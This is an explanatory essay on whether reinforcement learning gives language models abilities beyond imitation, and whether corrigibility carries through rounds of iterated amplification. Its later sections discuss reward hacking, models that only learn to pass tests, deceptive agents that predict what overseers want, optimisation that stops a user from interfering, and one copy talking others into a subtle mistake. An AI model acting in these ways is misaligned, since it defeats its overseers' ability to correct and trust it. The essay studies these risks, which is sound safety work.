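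Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version 20, only one of which the base model had missed. They concluded that the base model's abilities set the limit for its trained version. By contrast, a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitating a stronger model had expanded what the small model could do, as iterated amplification requires, although DeepSeek-R1 owed much of its own strength to reinforcement learning.

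### Objections to the test

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained models scored higher than the base models at every number of attempts.

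Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest questions the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 of these questions. They also removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the pattern remained. It also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Lucky guesses explain part of the base models' advantage but probably not all of it.

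A mathematical argument also supports their conclusion, but only weakly. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so it cannot directly raise the probability of an answer that starts at exactly zero. But a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so this rules out very little. In practice, the limit comes from the number of samples. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) argues that current methods mostly preserve what the base model can solve, but does not claim that they always must.

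Training on one problem also changes how the model handles others. Suppose a long problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts, so neither a pass@256 test nor training on that problem is likely to produce a success. If training on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the long one about 21% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the appearance of new abilities to this effect, in which a model becomes more reliable at steps it already knew and can then solve problems that were practically out of reach.

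The length of training may also matter. The 2025 paper *ProRL* argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with very many attempts. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describes *ProRL*'s results as mixed, with the model's abilities continuing to expand on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but reaching a plateau on others.

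### Why the number of solvable problems can fall

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the falling scores at many attempts. The training used eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model probably solves the problem often enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model repeat its most common solutions and stop producing others, including approaches that a different problem needs. Most updates in ordinary training come from problems the model can already solve this often.

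They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems. On two harder test sets, the average score for a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved, so the gains did not show in the overall score.

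Individual changes of this sort are weak evidence, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and may then solve it in the next test by luck. In a further, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. DeepSeek's formula would have given all eight answers an advantage of zero, but Chen and colleagues penalised them, which shifts probability towards answers the model has not yet tried, some of which may be right.

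They turned this into a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. On the 2025 AIME, the base model solved 53.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, DeepSeek's algorithm lowered this to 46.7%, and the new method raised it to 63.3%. The test has 30 problems, so the new method solved three more than the base model. On the other three tests, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. The new method mainly prevented the loss seen with DeepSeek's algorithm, and the evidence that it adds much ability comes from only a few problems.

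Chen and colleagues also caution that some of the improvement after short training comes from the model putting its answers where the checker reads them. When they accepted a marked answer anywhere in the response, the base model's scores rose on every test.

### Building new methods from old steps

When a model is tested on mathematics problems, it is unclear what it had already seen in its training text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented task. The task uses strings of letters and rules for replacing them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". During pretraining, the model saw long chains of single replacements, some of which lengthened the string and some of which shortened it. During reinforcement learning, it had to reduce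 a long string to one target letter, and it got a reward if its work was in the right format and ended at that letter.

The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems in the usual way, one replacement at a time. It needed a shortcut, such as combining the two rules above to turn "bae" directly into "a". The pretraining examples never included such a combined step, and the reward did not require one.

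Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards it could solve problems of the hardest kind within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, so they saw that the model first became better at single replacements. Much later it started to combine them, and then it reused the combinations that worked.

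They also tried rejection fine-tuning, a simple form of expert iteration in which the model imitates only its own successful answers. The model improved faster at first but then stopped improving. Answers that were correct by luck often contained an invalid step, which the model copied. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures on the same problem, so it discouraged invalid steps that were more common among the failures. Both methods used the same problems and the same checker, so the comparison illustrates well what imitation misses by ignoring failures.

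The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. The researchers first taught it to remove one component at a time. In four groups of 40 circuits that were too long for this approach, it rarely found a solution even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective groups within 16 attempts, and every solution included at least one valid combined step. On 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had never required.

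This is the best evidence that rewards can produce methods the starting model practically never used. But the shortcuts follow from rules the model already knew, and it couldn't solve the harder problems mainly because the researchers limited how much working it could write. With more room, it might have solved some of them without the shortcuts. Human experts also get better partly by turning long calculations into single steps, so this counts as learning, though it falls short of inventing a new concept.

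What the model could discover through reward also depended on how steps were arranged in the pretraining text it had learned to imitate. It found shortcuts when the text contained runs of several shortening steps. When the text contained about as many of these steps but they were more scattered, the model seldom learned to combine them.

### Searching for information

A model with tools can use what it learns from one action to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model more when it uses tools this way. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and questions that needed two searches, with the second depending on the first. For instance, finding the nationality of a film's director requires first finding out who directed the film.

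With 64 attempts, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained model gained five questions that the original had missed and lost one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do, but a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about one time in five. On mathematics problems, which the training had not covered, the trained model gained three and lost three, so some questions switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

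The comparison with imitation is better supported. Another copy of the model learned from expert demonstrations on the same 200 training problems and solved only 73 of the 100 questions. The model trained on rewards solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved.

### Where the dispute stands

Some researchers still hold that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the answer "decisive" based on a test of Qwen3-14B, whose score with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had only 30 problems, so the model solved 19 instead of 20, a difference too small to settle the question. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a more careful case. It accepts that such training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the model can already find easily, and treats this as a fault that better training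 objectives can reduce.

Differences between the starting models may explain some of the conflict between these results. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model increased the share of GSM8K problems it could solve in 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes checking beforehand whether the model ever produces a complete solution and whether it has mastered the individual steps. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that already produced some complete solutions, and knowing the steps was not enough. When the researchers first taught a model to combine steps, so that it sometimes succeeded, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

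This suggests that developers can go further in stages. They can start with problems the model occasionally solves, train until it solves them reliably, and then move on to harder ones it can now sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for this approach because training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. As in iterated amplification, each round of training can make the next one possible.

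The view that further training only selects from what a model can already do therefore fits short training on familiar problems quite well, but fits long training on progressively harder problems less well. These studies all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones, so they do not settle how much the largest training runs add.

### How much training goes to reinforcement learning

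Little public information exists about how much computation this training uses. OpenAI described o1's reinforcement learning as large-scale, but the system card gives no figure. DeepSeek published enough settings to calculate an upper limit for R1-Zero. Its training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had been the maximum length allowed, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained the base model. Each token takes more computation in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it before learning from it, but this stage probably took no more than a few per cent of the total computation.

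Other developers have since claimed much larger shares. xAI announced in 2025 that it trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. The announcement is weaker evidence than published settings, and it covers only one model.

The share of computation used for reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose by 62 percentage points during reinforcement learning, which used little computation compared with pretraining. Even when that share is small, a model may no longer behave much like the imitator it started as.

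### Where there is no checker

A checker can work without being given the solution in advance. A program can pass its tests, and a formal proof can pass a proof-checking program, even if no human could have written either. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate effectively, however complex it is for humans.

Many tasks have no such checker. Guo and colleagues give writing as an example. Developers can train a second model to score essays, but the model being trained may find ways to get high scores without writing well. DeepSeek avoided scoring models for reasoning tasks. In the final stage of training R1, it used scores based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

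Slow checks also limit reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little of it on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 improved only modestly on such work. Even when attempts can be checked, what the model learns may not carry over to other work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites evidence that models can improve on optimisation problems by learning superficial rules of thumb, and that reasoning learned from checkable problems helps much less with general questions.

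Research involves both kinds of task. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem was worth proving. dxu's doubts about scaffolding concerned this second kind of judgement, for which outcome-based training has no ready-made score.

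## Is a step beyond imitation needed for superintelligence?

The third premise of the argument is that a superintelligent model must get its extra ability from a step other than imitation. People who accept this may mean that developers do use such a step, that it is the cheapest way to reach superhuman ability, or that it is the only way. The difference matters for obedience because a developer that valued obedience enough could pay more to avoid outcome-based reinforcement learning if it is only the cheapest method, but not if it is necessary.

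### What developers use, and what it saves

There is little doubt that developers use a step beyond imitation. Examples include o1, DeepSeek-R1 and an experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours instead of minutes had produced surprising gains.

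The evidence on how much human labor imitation would require is strongest where a computer can check the work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the prominent reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. At an hour per proof, writing that many would take 50,000 people a year of full-time work. Silver and Sutton add that developers have used up most of the human text that could improve a strong model, or soon will.

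The saving is less clear without a checker. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has stressed that reasoning models improve quickly in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to verify, but that it is less certain how well they generalise to other fields.

An alternative without rewards might also be affordable. In 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies risks from AI, described letting a model reflect at length, training a new model on its considered answers, and repeating the process. His very rough guess was that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think. Large AI companies could easily afford the low end. The claim that outcome-based training is cheapest is therefore convincing for mathematics and programming but unproven for most other work. Where it holds,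 competition may force developers to train this way even if it isn't necessary.

### Why text prediction might level off

Cotton-Barratt expected progress from prediction alone to slow somewhere near the level of the best humans. A common argument against this is that there is nothing special about human ability, so a machine that approaches it quickly will soon surpass it. He answered that this does not apply to a machine that gets its abilities by emulating what people write, and he called it a mistake in principle to extrapolate the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far-superhuman range.

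Yudkowsky's list of primes seems to contradict this, since predicting it takes more ability than any person has. But Cotton-Barratt distinguished a perfect predictor of everything people might write from the best predictor that developers could train with existing text and computers. The perfect predictor might know more than humanity does, but the trainable one can do only a limited amount of calculation per token and has little to learn from when people understand a subject badly or rarely write about it. His limit is therefore a forecast about practical models. He also allowed that abilities that come from the training process itself, such as finding patterns in data, could exceed human ability.

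Silver and Sutton reach a similar conclusion from the history of ideas. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton argue that without such tests, an AI only repeats what people already believe. They also think that human judges limit what a model can learn, because it can't learn a better strategy from raters who fail to see its merits.

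Their history shows that a model needs new facts, but not that those facts must come as rewards. A predictor trained on measurements from a new telescope also learns something that nobody knew before. Cotton-Barratt's forecast doesn't show that rewards are necessary either. He thought that training on success could take models to strong superintelligence, but that repeated reflection, which uses no score for results, could too.

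### The sealed box

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also devised the thought experiment about inventing linear algebra in one-hour shifts, has tried to close this gap. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and leaving them there for the equivalent of thousands of years. Between 30,000 BC and today, people built all of science and technology without an outside teacher. To pass the test, the models would have to make comparable progress with no new human data. Byrnes reasons as follows:

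1. The models have to keep their new knowledge somewhere, either in the text they read as they work or in their parameters.
2. Text is not enough, because models cope badly with a large body of connected ideas when nothing like it appeared in their training. The new ideas therefore have to change the parameters.
3. Something has to decide which ideas to train on. If the models train on whatever seems right to them, their errors will accumulate until the process breaks down.
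4. The decision therefore has to depend on results.
5. Over the centuries, the effect of this selection outgrows that of the original human text.

Byrnes believes that today's kind of language model would fail whatever its developers did. He claims that if a system did succeed, it would need this kind of selection, and he concludes from the last step that it would become ruthless.

The worry about errors is reasonable. Suppose a new result depends on 100 earlier ones, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%, so errors would soon build up in a civilisation that never tested its ideas. If a test catches nine out of ten mistakes before anyone builds on them, the chance rises to about 90%.

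But selection by results does not require training by reward. A chemist gives up a hypothesis when a failed reaction provides evidence against it, and a model that imitates chemists could do the same. The model would weigh the experimental evidence as a person would, and training would copy the conclusions that survived. One participant in the discussion similarly suggested that models might use the human-like judgement and social instincts they had already imitated to guide their further learning. This would work only if the imitated judgement remained sound in fields that no human had ever seen. Human judgement has remained sound in new fields so far, but people's brains change as they learn.

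### Can a model imitate learning?

Several of Byrnes's critics argue that imitation has no ceiling in principle, because people invented writing and mathematics with nobody to copy, and a complete imitation of people could invent such things too. Byrnes replies that a model copies what people know at each stage, but not how they get from one stage to the next. He thinks that if 1,000 people kept diaries while studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, for a month, a model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and the usual beginners' misunderstandings. It would not learn how to make sense of a subject that nobody had written about.

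He makes a related point with Go. If no human had ever played the game, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learns from its own games, would still master it. So copying existing Go players isn't the only way to make a good one. This does not refute the critics, because people who had never seen Go could learn it from the rules by practising, and a complete imitation of people could do the same.

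Byrnes proposed a test of whether a model can imitate practice. Researchers would train AlphaZero on chess up to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500, and save its state at every stage. They would train an ordinary network on this record of improvement, freeze its parameters, and see whether it could continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human. Byrnes was sure it could not. His opponent thought a future imitator could, if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

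Another participant described how a language model could improve at Go by writing out about 200 board positions that might arise over the next two moves, estimating how good each one is, and using the results to correct its estimate of the current position. It would then train on the correction and repeat the process. Byrnes did not dispute this, but the model would no longer be frozen, because it would be learning from its own search, as AlphaZero does.

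Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a reason to expect frozen models to fail. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and each layer builds on the ones before it. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its prompt and asking questions that the books do not answer. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. Byrnes argues that it would have to work through this chain again for every token and would run out of layers. Notes would not help, since the model would have to process them in the same way as the textbooks. A human student, by contrast, changes as she reads, so after a few weeks the early chapters are easy for her.

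One commenter replied that writing things down helps because it carries what a model's last layers computed back to its first layers. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, though the commenter agreed that current models are bad at this. Another commenter pointed to a method Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network converts a document directly into a small change to a model's parameters. Byrnes did not accept this as real continual learning.

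The first of these commenters also argued that automating AI research may not require inventing a new field, because existing fields still have many easy improvements left to find. If so, models might help build a successor capable of inventing linear algebra, even if they could never invent it themselves.

Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. His argument about layers is plausible for a frozen model that has to absorb a whole new field, but it does not apply to a model that its developers keep training on what it has worked out. Byrnes leaves open whether such a system could succeed, but he would credit its progress to the program that assembles the data and runs the training rather than to imitation. By that standard, iterated amplification already goes beyond imitation. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as imitation, but a safety argument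 based on imitating humans would still need to show that it covers such a system.

### Routes that keep copying people

dxu's opponent in the 2024 exchange, who writes as tailcalled, imagined AI systems that pay people to learn new things and then imitate them. This avoids the problem of the sealed box by leaving the box open, so that new human discoveries keep coming in. But it also ties the models to the pace of human discovery. If 10,000 researchers take a decade to found a new field, the models can bring it to every laboratory the next day, but they cannot have it sooner.

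Models could speed up this research by doing the routine parts, but the parts only people can do would still limit its speed. The result might transform the economy, but the models would not think better than the people they copy. Tailcalled's picture therefore does not answer dxu's claim about superintelligence.

Iterated amplification is a more serious counterexample. If it worked on hard problems, outcome-based training would be unnecessary, because the model X only imitates its human-led team. Byrnes's question about selection also applies, because someone has to decide which of the team's conclusions are sound. The human, H, does this at first, but in later rounds H may not know the field well enough to judge.

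A defender could reply that H doesn't have to judge unaided, because H could ask for a formal proof or order an experiment and read the result, as the head of a laboratory does. This is reasonable, but Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme only on small problems with known solutions, so nobody knows whether it would work at the frontier of research.

These arguments suggest that a model needs some source of new, tested knowledge besides existing human text, but none of them shows that outcome-based training is necessary.

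### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026, models with mixed training began to produce what look like important discoveries, which the experiments on imitation alone had not produced. Most of the clearest cases are in mathematics.

In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May, the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten more long-standing problems.

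According to Quartz (2026), a model called Astra produced those ten results, each on a problem that had been open for at least ten years. They came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes them stronger evidence than most of what followed, although people still have to confirm that the formal statements match the intended problems.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it in parallel for about 88 hours, which adds up to roughly a century of work for one agent. Formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s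 AI solving problems*.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and that OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the allegation were true, the solution would be weaker evidence that a model can make a discovery on its own.

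The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Within a day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

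The manuscripts claim major results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared. Checking such work usually takes months or years.

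OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. This is not the model's success rate, because the company left out results it considered too minor. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed on.

Several mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen some of the problems itself, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, this is evidence against dxu's doubt that models can form promising hypotheses.

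On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. The first was a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a turning needle must sweep out. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The third was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis.

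A committee of five physicists kept the Yang–Mills proof private for about a month while checking it. After its release, Peter Woit of Columbia University disputed the claim that it solves half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory, and argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it contains few new ideas. Woit is a harsh critic of OpenAI's publicity, and he was judging only this manuscript. But a long proof with few new ideas would fit Byrnes's view that models use existing concepts very well and rarely invent useful ones.

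Astra's ten formal proofs are strong evidence that language models can discover something new in mathematics, even if many of the unchecked results fail. The proofs do not show superintelligence, which would require comparable ability across nearly all intellectual work, and most of that work has no equivalent of Lean to check results.

### Why the record does not single out one step

These models combine several ingredients, and OpenAI has said little about them. It described the training of its 2025 olympiad model only in outline, and The Decoder reported criticism that the company had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts with summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing resources it used and the number of problems it attempted, but did not publish the prompts or name the model. None of this shows how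 much of the model's ability came from prediction and how much from rewards.

Toyo Keizai cites OpenAI's statement that nearly all the October results came from one agent with one instruction, though some took several attempts. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's assistant. Most of these results therefore didn't need a large team of copies, although the Navier–Stokes result may have. They depended mainly on the trained model and its long reasoning. It's unclear whether a model trained only to imitate people could also reason productively for three hours or would stop making progress after ten minutes.

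Even if OpenAI showed that its model failed without reinforcement learning, that would prove only that this model needed it. Developers might have reached the same results in another way, such as through more rounds of amplification.

### A comparison that would decide it

AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program didn't need human games by training without them. For language models, the informative experiment would be to leave out outcome-based training and see whether they could still reach superintelligence.

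Researchers could train three copies of one base model further, using the same amount of computation for each. They would train one to predict more human writing, another through iterated amplification with people leading the teams, and the third through outcome-based reinforcement learning. They would then test all three on a fixed list of open problems, allowing each the same thinking time and number of attempts, and use Lean to check the answers.

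To train a model only to imitate humans, researchers would have to use writing that predates reasoning models or filter out text that such models produced. Yue and colleagues found that a small model that imitated DeepSeek-R1 gained abilities its base model lacked. A model that only imitated recent web pages could therefore owe some of its ability to the rewards used to train another model.

Suppose the reward-trained copy solved 36 of 400 problems and the copy trained on human writing solved none. The second copy's true success rate would then very probably be below 0.75%. Outcome-based training would have a large advantage at that amount of computation, but the imitator might still solve some problems with ten times as much, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several amounts. If the imitator's score kept rising, outcome-based training would look like a way to get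 the same results with less computation. If its score levelled off while the reward-trained copy continued to improve, it would become much more likely that outcome-based training is necessary. The result for the copy trained by iterated amplification would show whether any step that gives the model a better demonstrator is enough, or whether rewards are required.

No one appears to have published a comparison like this at the scale of the leading models, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for two models they expect to be worse. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be cheaper, because a small model might be enough to test his point about layers. Researchers could run it on two models, one trained by imitation alone and one also trained with rewards to write useful notes for itself. If only the reward-trained model could build on the textbooks, that would support the view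 that outcome-based training provides something imitation does not. If both failed, they would probably be missing a way to keep learning, which rewards alone had not provided.

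## Does obedience survive iterated amplification?

In the version of iterated amplification that only imitates, a model could in principle become superhuman without ever getting a reward for results. If its good conduct also carried over from round to round, developers would not have to pay for safety with capability, as dxu thought they must. Christiano's argument that it would carry over concerns corrigibility rather than obedience, and it has the form of an induction:

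1. The first model imitates a corrigible person, so it is corrigible.
2. If a model is corrigible, a corrigible person working with copies of it makes a corrigible team.
3. If the team is corrigible, a model trained on its answers is corrigible.
4. So every later model is corrigible, however capable it becomes.

The first premise only requires H, the person who leads the team, to play the part of a corrigible assistant, so it can hold even though few people would let an employer rewrite their motives. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes this part as being honest, volunteering useful information and following the other person's instructions. A carefully chosen person can do that for a working day. Most criticism concerns the next two premises, which have to hold in every round.

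### The broad basin

If each round loses a little corrigibility, many rounds could lose all of it. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that small losses tend to be corrected. An agent that simply pursues a slightly wrong idea of what its user values will build a successor with the same mistake, but a corrigible agent wants its successor to share the user's actual preferences and knows that the user would want the mistake corrected. He therefore describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", where a system that starts anywhere inside moves towards the middle. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an AI could help with this by advising its overseer on how to design better oversight, assisting while the overseer judges, or overseeing a more capable successor itself.

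Christiano also thinks the basin is easy to enter, because an agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be deceived. A smarter agent will predict this better. But a deceptive agent can predict it equally well, so the prediction helps only if the agent acts on what its user would approve of. Christiano makes an exception for agents that cooperate only because cooperation serves long-term values they nearly share with the user, since a slight difference in values could turn such an agent into an adversary.

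Developers can also repair only the faults they can find. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares them to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake, but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can find and fix leaks on the lake, but once the tests reveal nothing more, the builder needs a theory of storms. The storm stands for the conditions after an AI system has helped to redesign itself and thought hard about its own aims. Developers often train against examples of bad behaviour, which may remove the cause or may only teach the model to pass the test.

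Suppose each round of training adds ten faults, eight of them detectable, and repair then removes three quarters of all detectable faults. The number of detectable faults levels off at about three. The two undetectable faults from each round remain, so after ten rounds there are 20. In this example, the basin exists only for detectable faults.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* concludes that this way of developing AI is almost certain to fail. It bases that estimate on imagined faults that would survive every test, and it acknowledges that looking for such faults can exaggerate the risk. The concern about undetectable faults doesn't depend on the estimate.

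In 2026 Anthropic described research on whether AI agents can do some of the repairs by training models to be less deceptive, less flattering and harder to trick into breaking their rules. The researchers chose these faults partly because public benchmarks measure them, and contrasted them with problems such as supervising work that people can't easily judge. Even complete success would therefore support the basin argument only for faults that developers already know how to measure.

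### Good parts and a bad whole

In 2018 MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, published his objections to iterated amplification with Christiano's replies inserted. He first objected to the second premise, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person in a room knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, so that the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that the room understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Likewise, he argued, good people who each carry out one step of a program can't make the program good, because none of them knows what the program is doing.

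Yudkowsky called the proposed team a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which people work for one day, pass messages and never see the whole. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. He did not see how workers who could learn only algebra in a day would invent it, except by blindly running a program that does the real thinking. This resembles Byrnes's example of linear algebra, but Yudkowsky's main concern was control, because workers who do not understand a design cannot tell whether it serves a good purpose.

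Christiano replied that systems go wrong through harmful optimization, in which some process searches for whatever scores well by a harmful measure. He wanted to start with agents that do no such searching and combine them without introducing any. He did not claim that a whole inherits the goodness of its parts, and he agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimization. The second premise therefore needs an extra condition on how the team works.

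*Universality and security amplification* gives an example of how easily a team could break this condition. One copy describes what the user wants, and another works out which behaviour would best satisfy that description. Both tasks look harmless, but the best way to satisfy a fixed description may be to stop the user from interfering, even if the description is wrong. In a later discussion, Christiano suggested asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess, which gives the system a reason to check with the user. H has to know that this wording is safer, and Christiano did not expect good sense to be enough for that. He hoped researchers would develop a better theory of which kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible.

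ARC makes a similar point about explaining what happens inside an AI system. Checking that each component is simple and harmless is not enough, because deception can arise from how the components interact. The components must also be unable to coordinate. To ensure this, ARC proposes requiring them to be independent as well as simple, but copies of one model working on the same request are far from independent.

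Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, because a team of copies has no outside score, such as the result of a game, and can rely only on its own judgement. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. The lack of a score protects the scheme from reward hacking, but it also leaves nothing outside the team to reveal a gradual change in its aims.

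### Ten thousand calls

Even a team that works in the right way will sometimes contain a copy that misbehaves. Suppose an answer depends on 10,000 calls to a model, each call has one chance in 10,000 of a harmful failure, and one failure is enough to spoil the answer. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If three copies handle each call, the system can take the majority answer. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on a given call is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or three in 100 million. Over 10,000 calls, the chance of at least one bad majority is about 0.03%.

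If every failure comes from a flaw that all three copies share, they fail together, and the chance of at least one bad majority is still 63%. If only a tenth of the failures are shared, the chance is about 9.5%, more than 300 times as high as with independent copies.

Christiano uses the term **reliability amplification** for the task of combining mostly corrigible agents into a more dependable group. He imagines that on one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Several copies of him would be very unlikely to feel it on the same day, so the others could overrule the one that did.

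Voting is harder when a question has many acceptable answers. Christiano proposed that three copies discuss a problem, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. If 99 possible answers are good and one is bad, but the copies can't agree on a good one, voting may not reduce the 1% risk at all. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the other two could also persuade them to make a subtle mistake.

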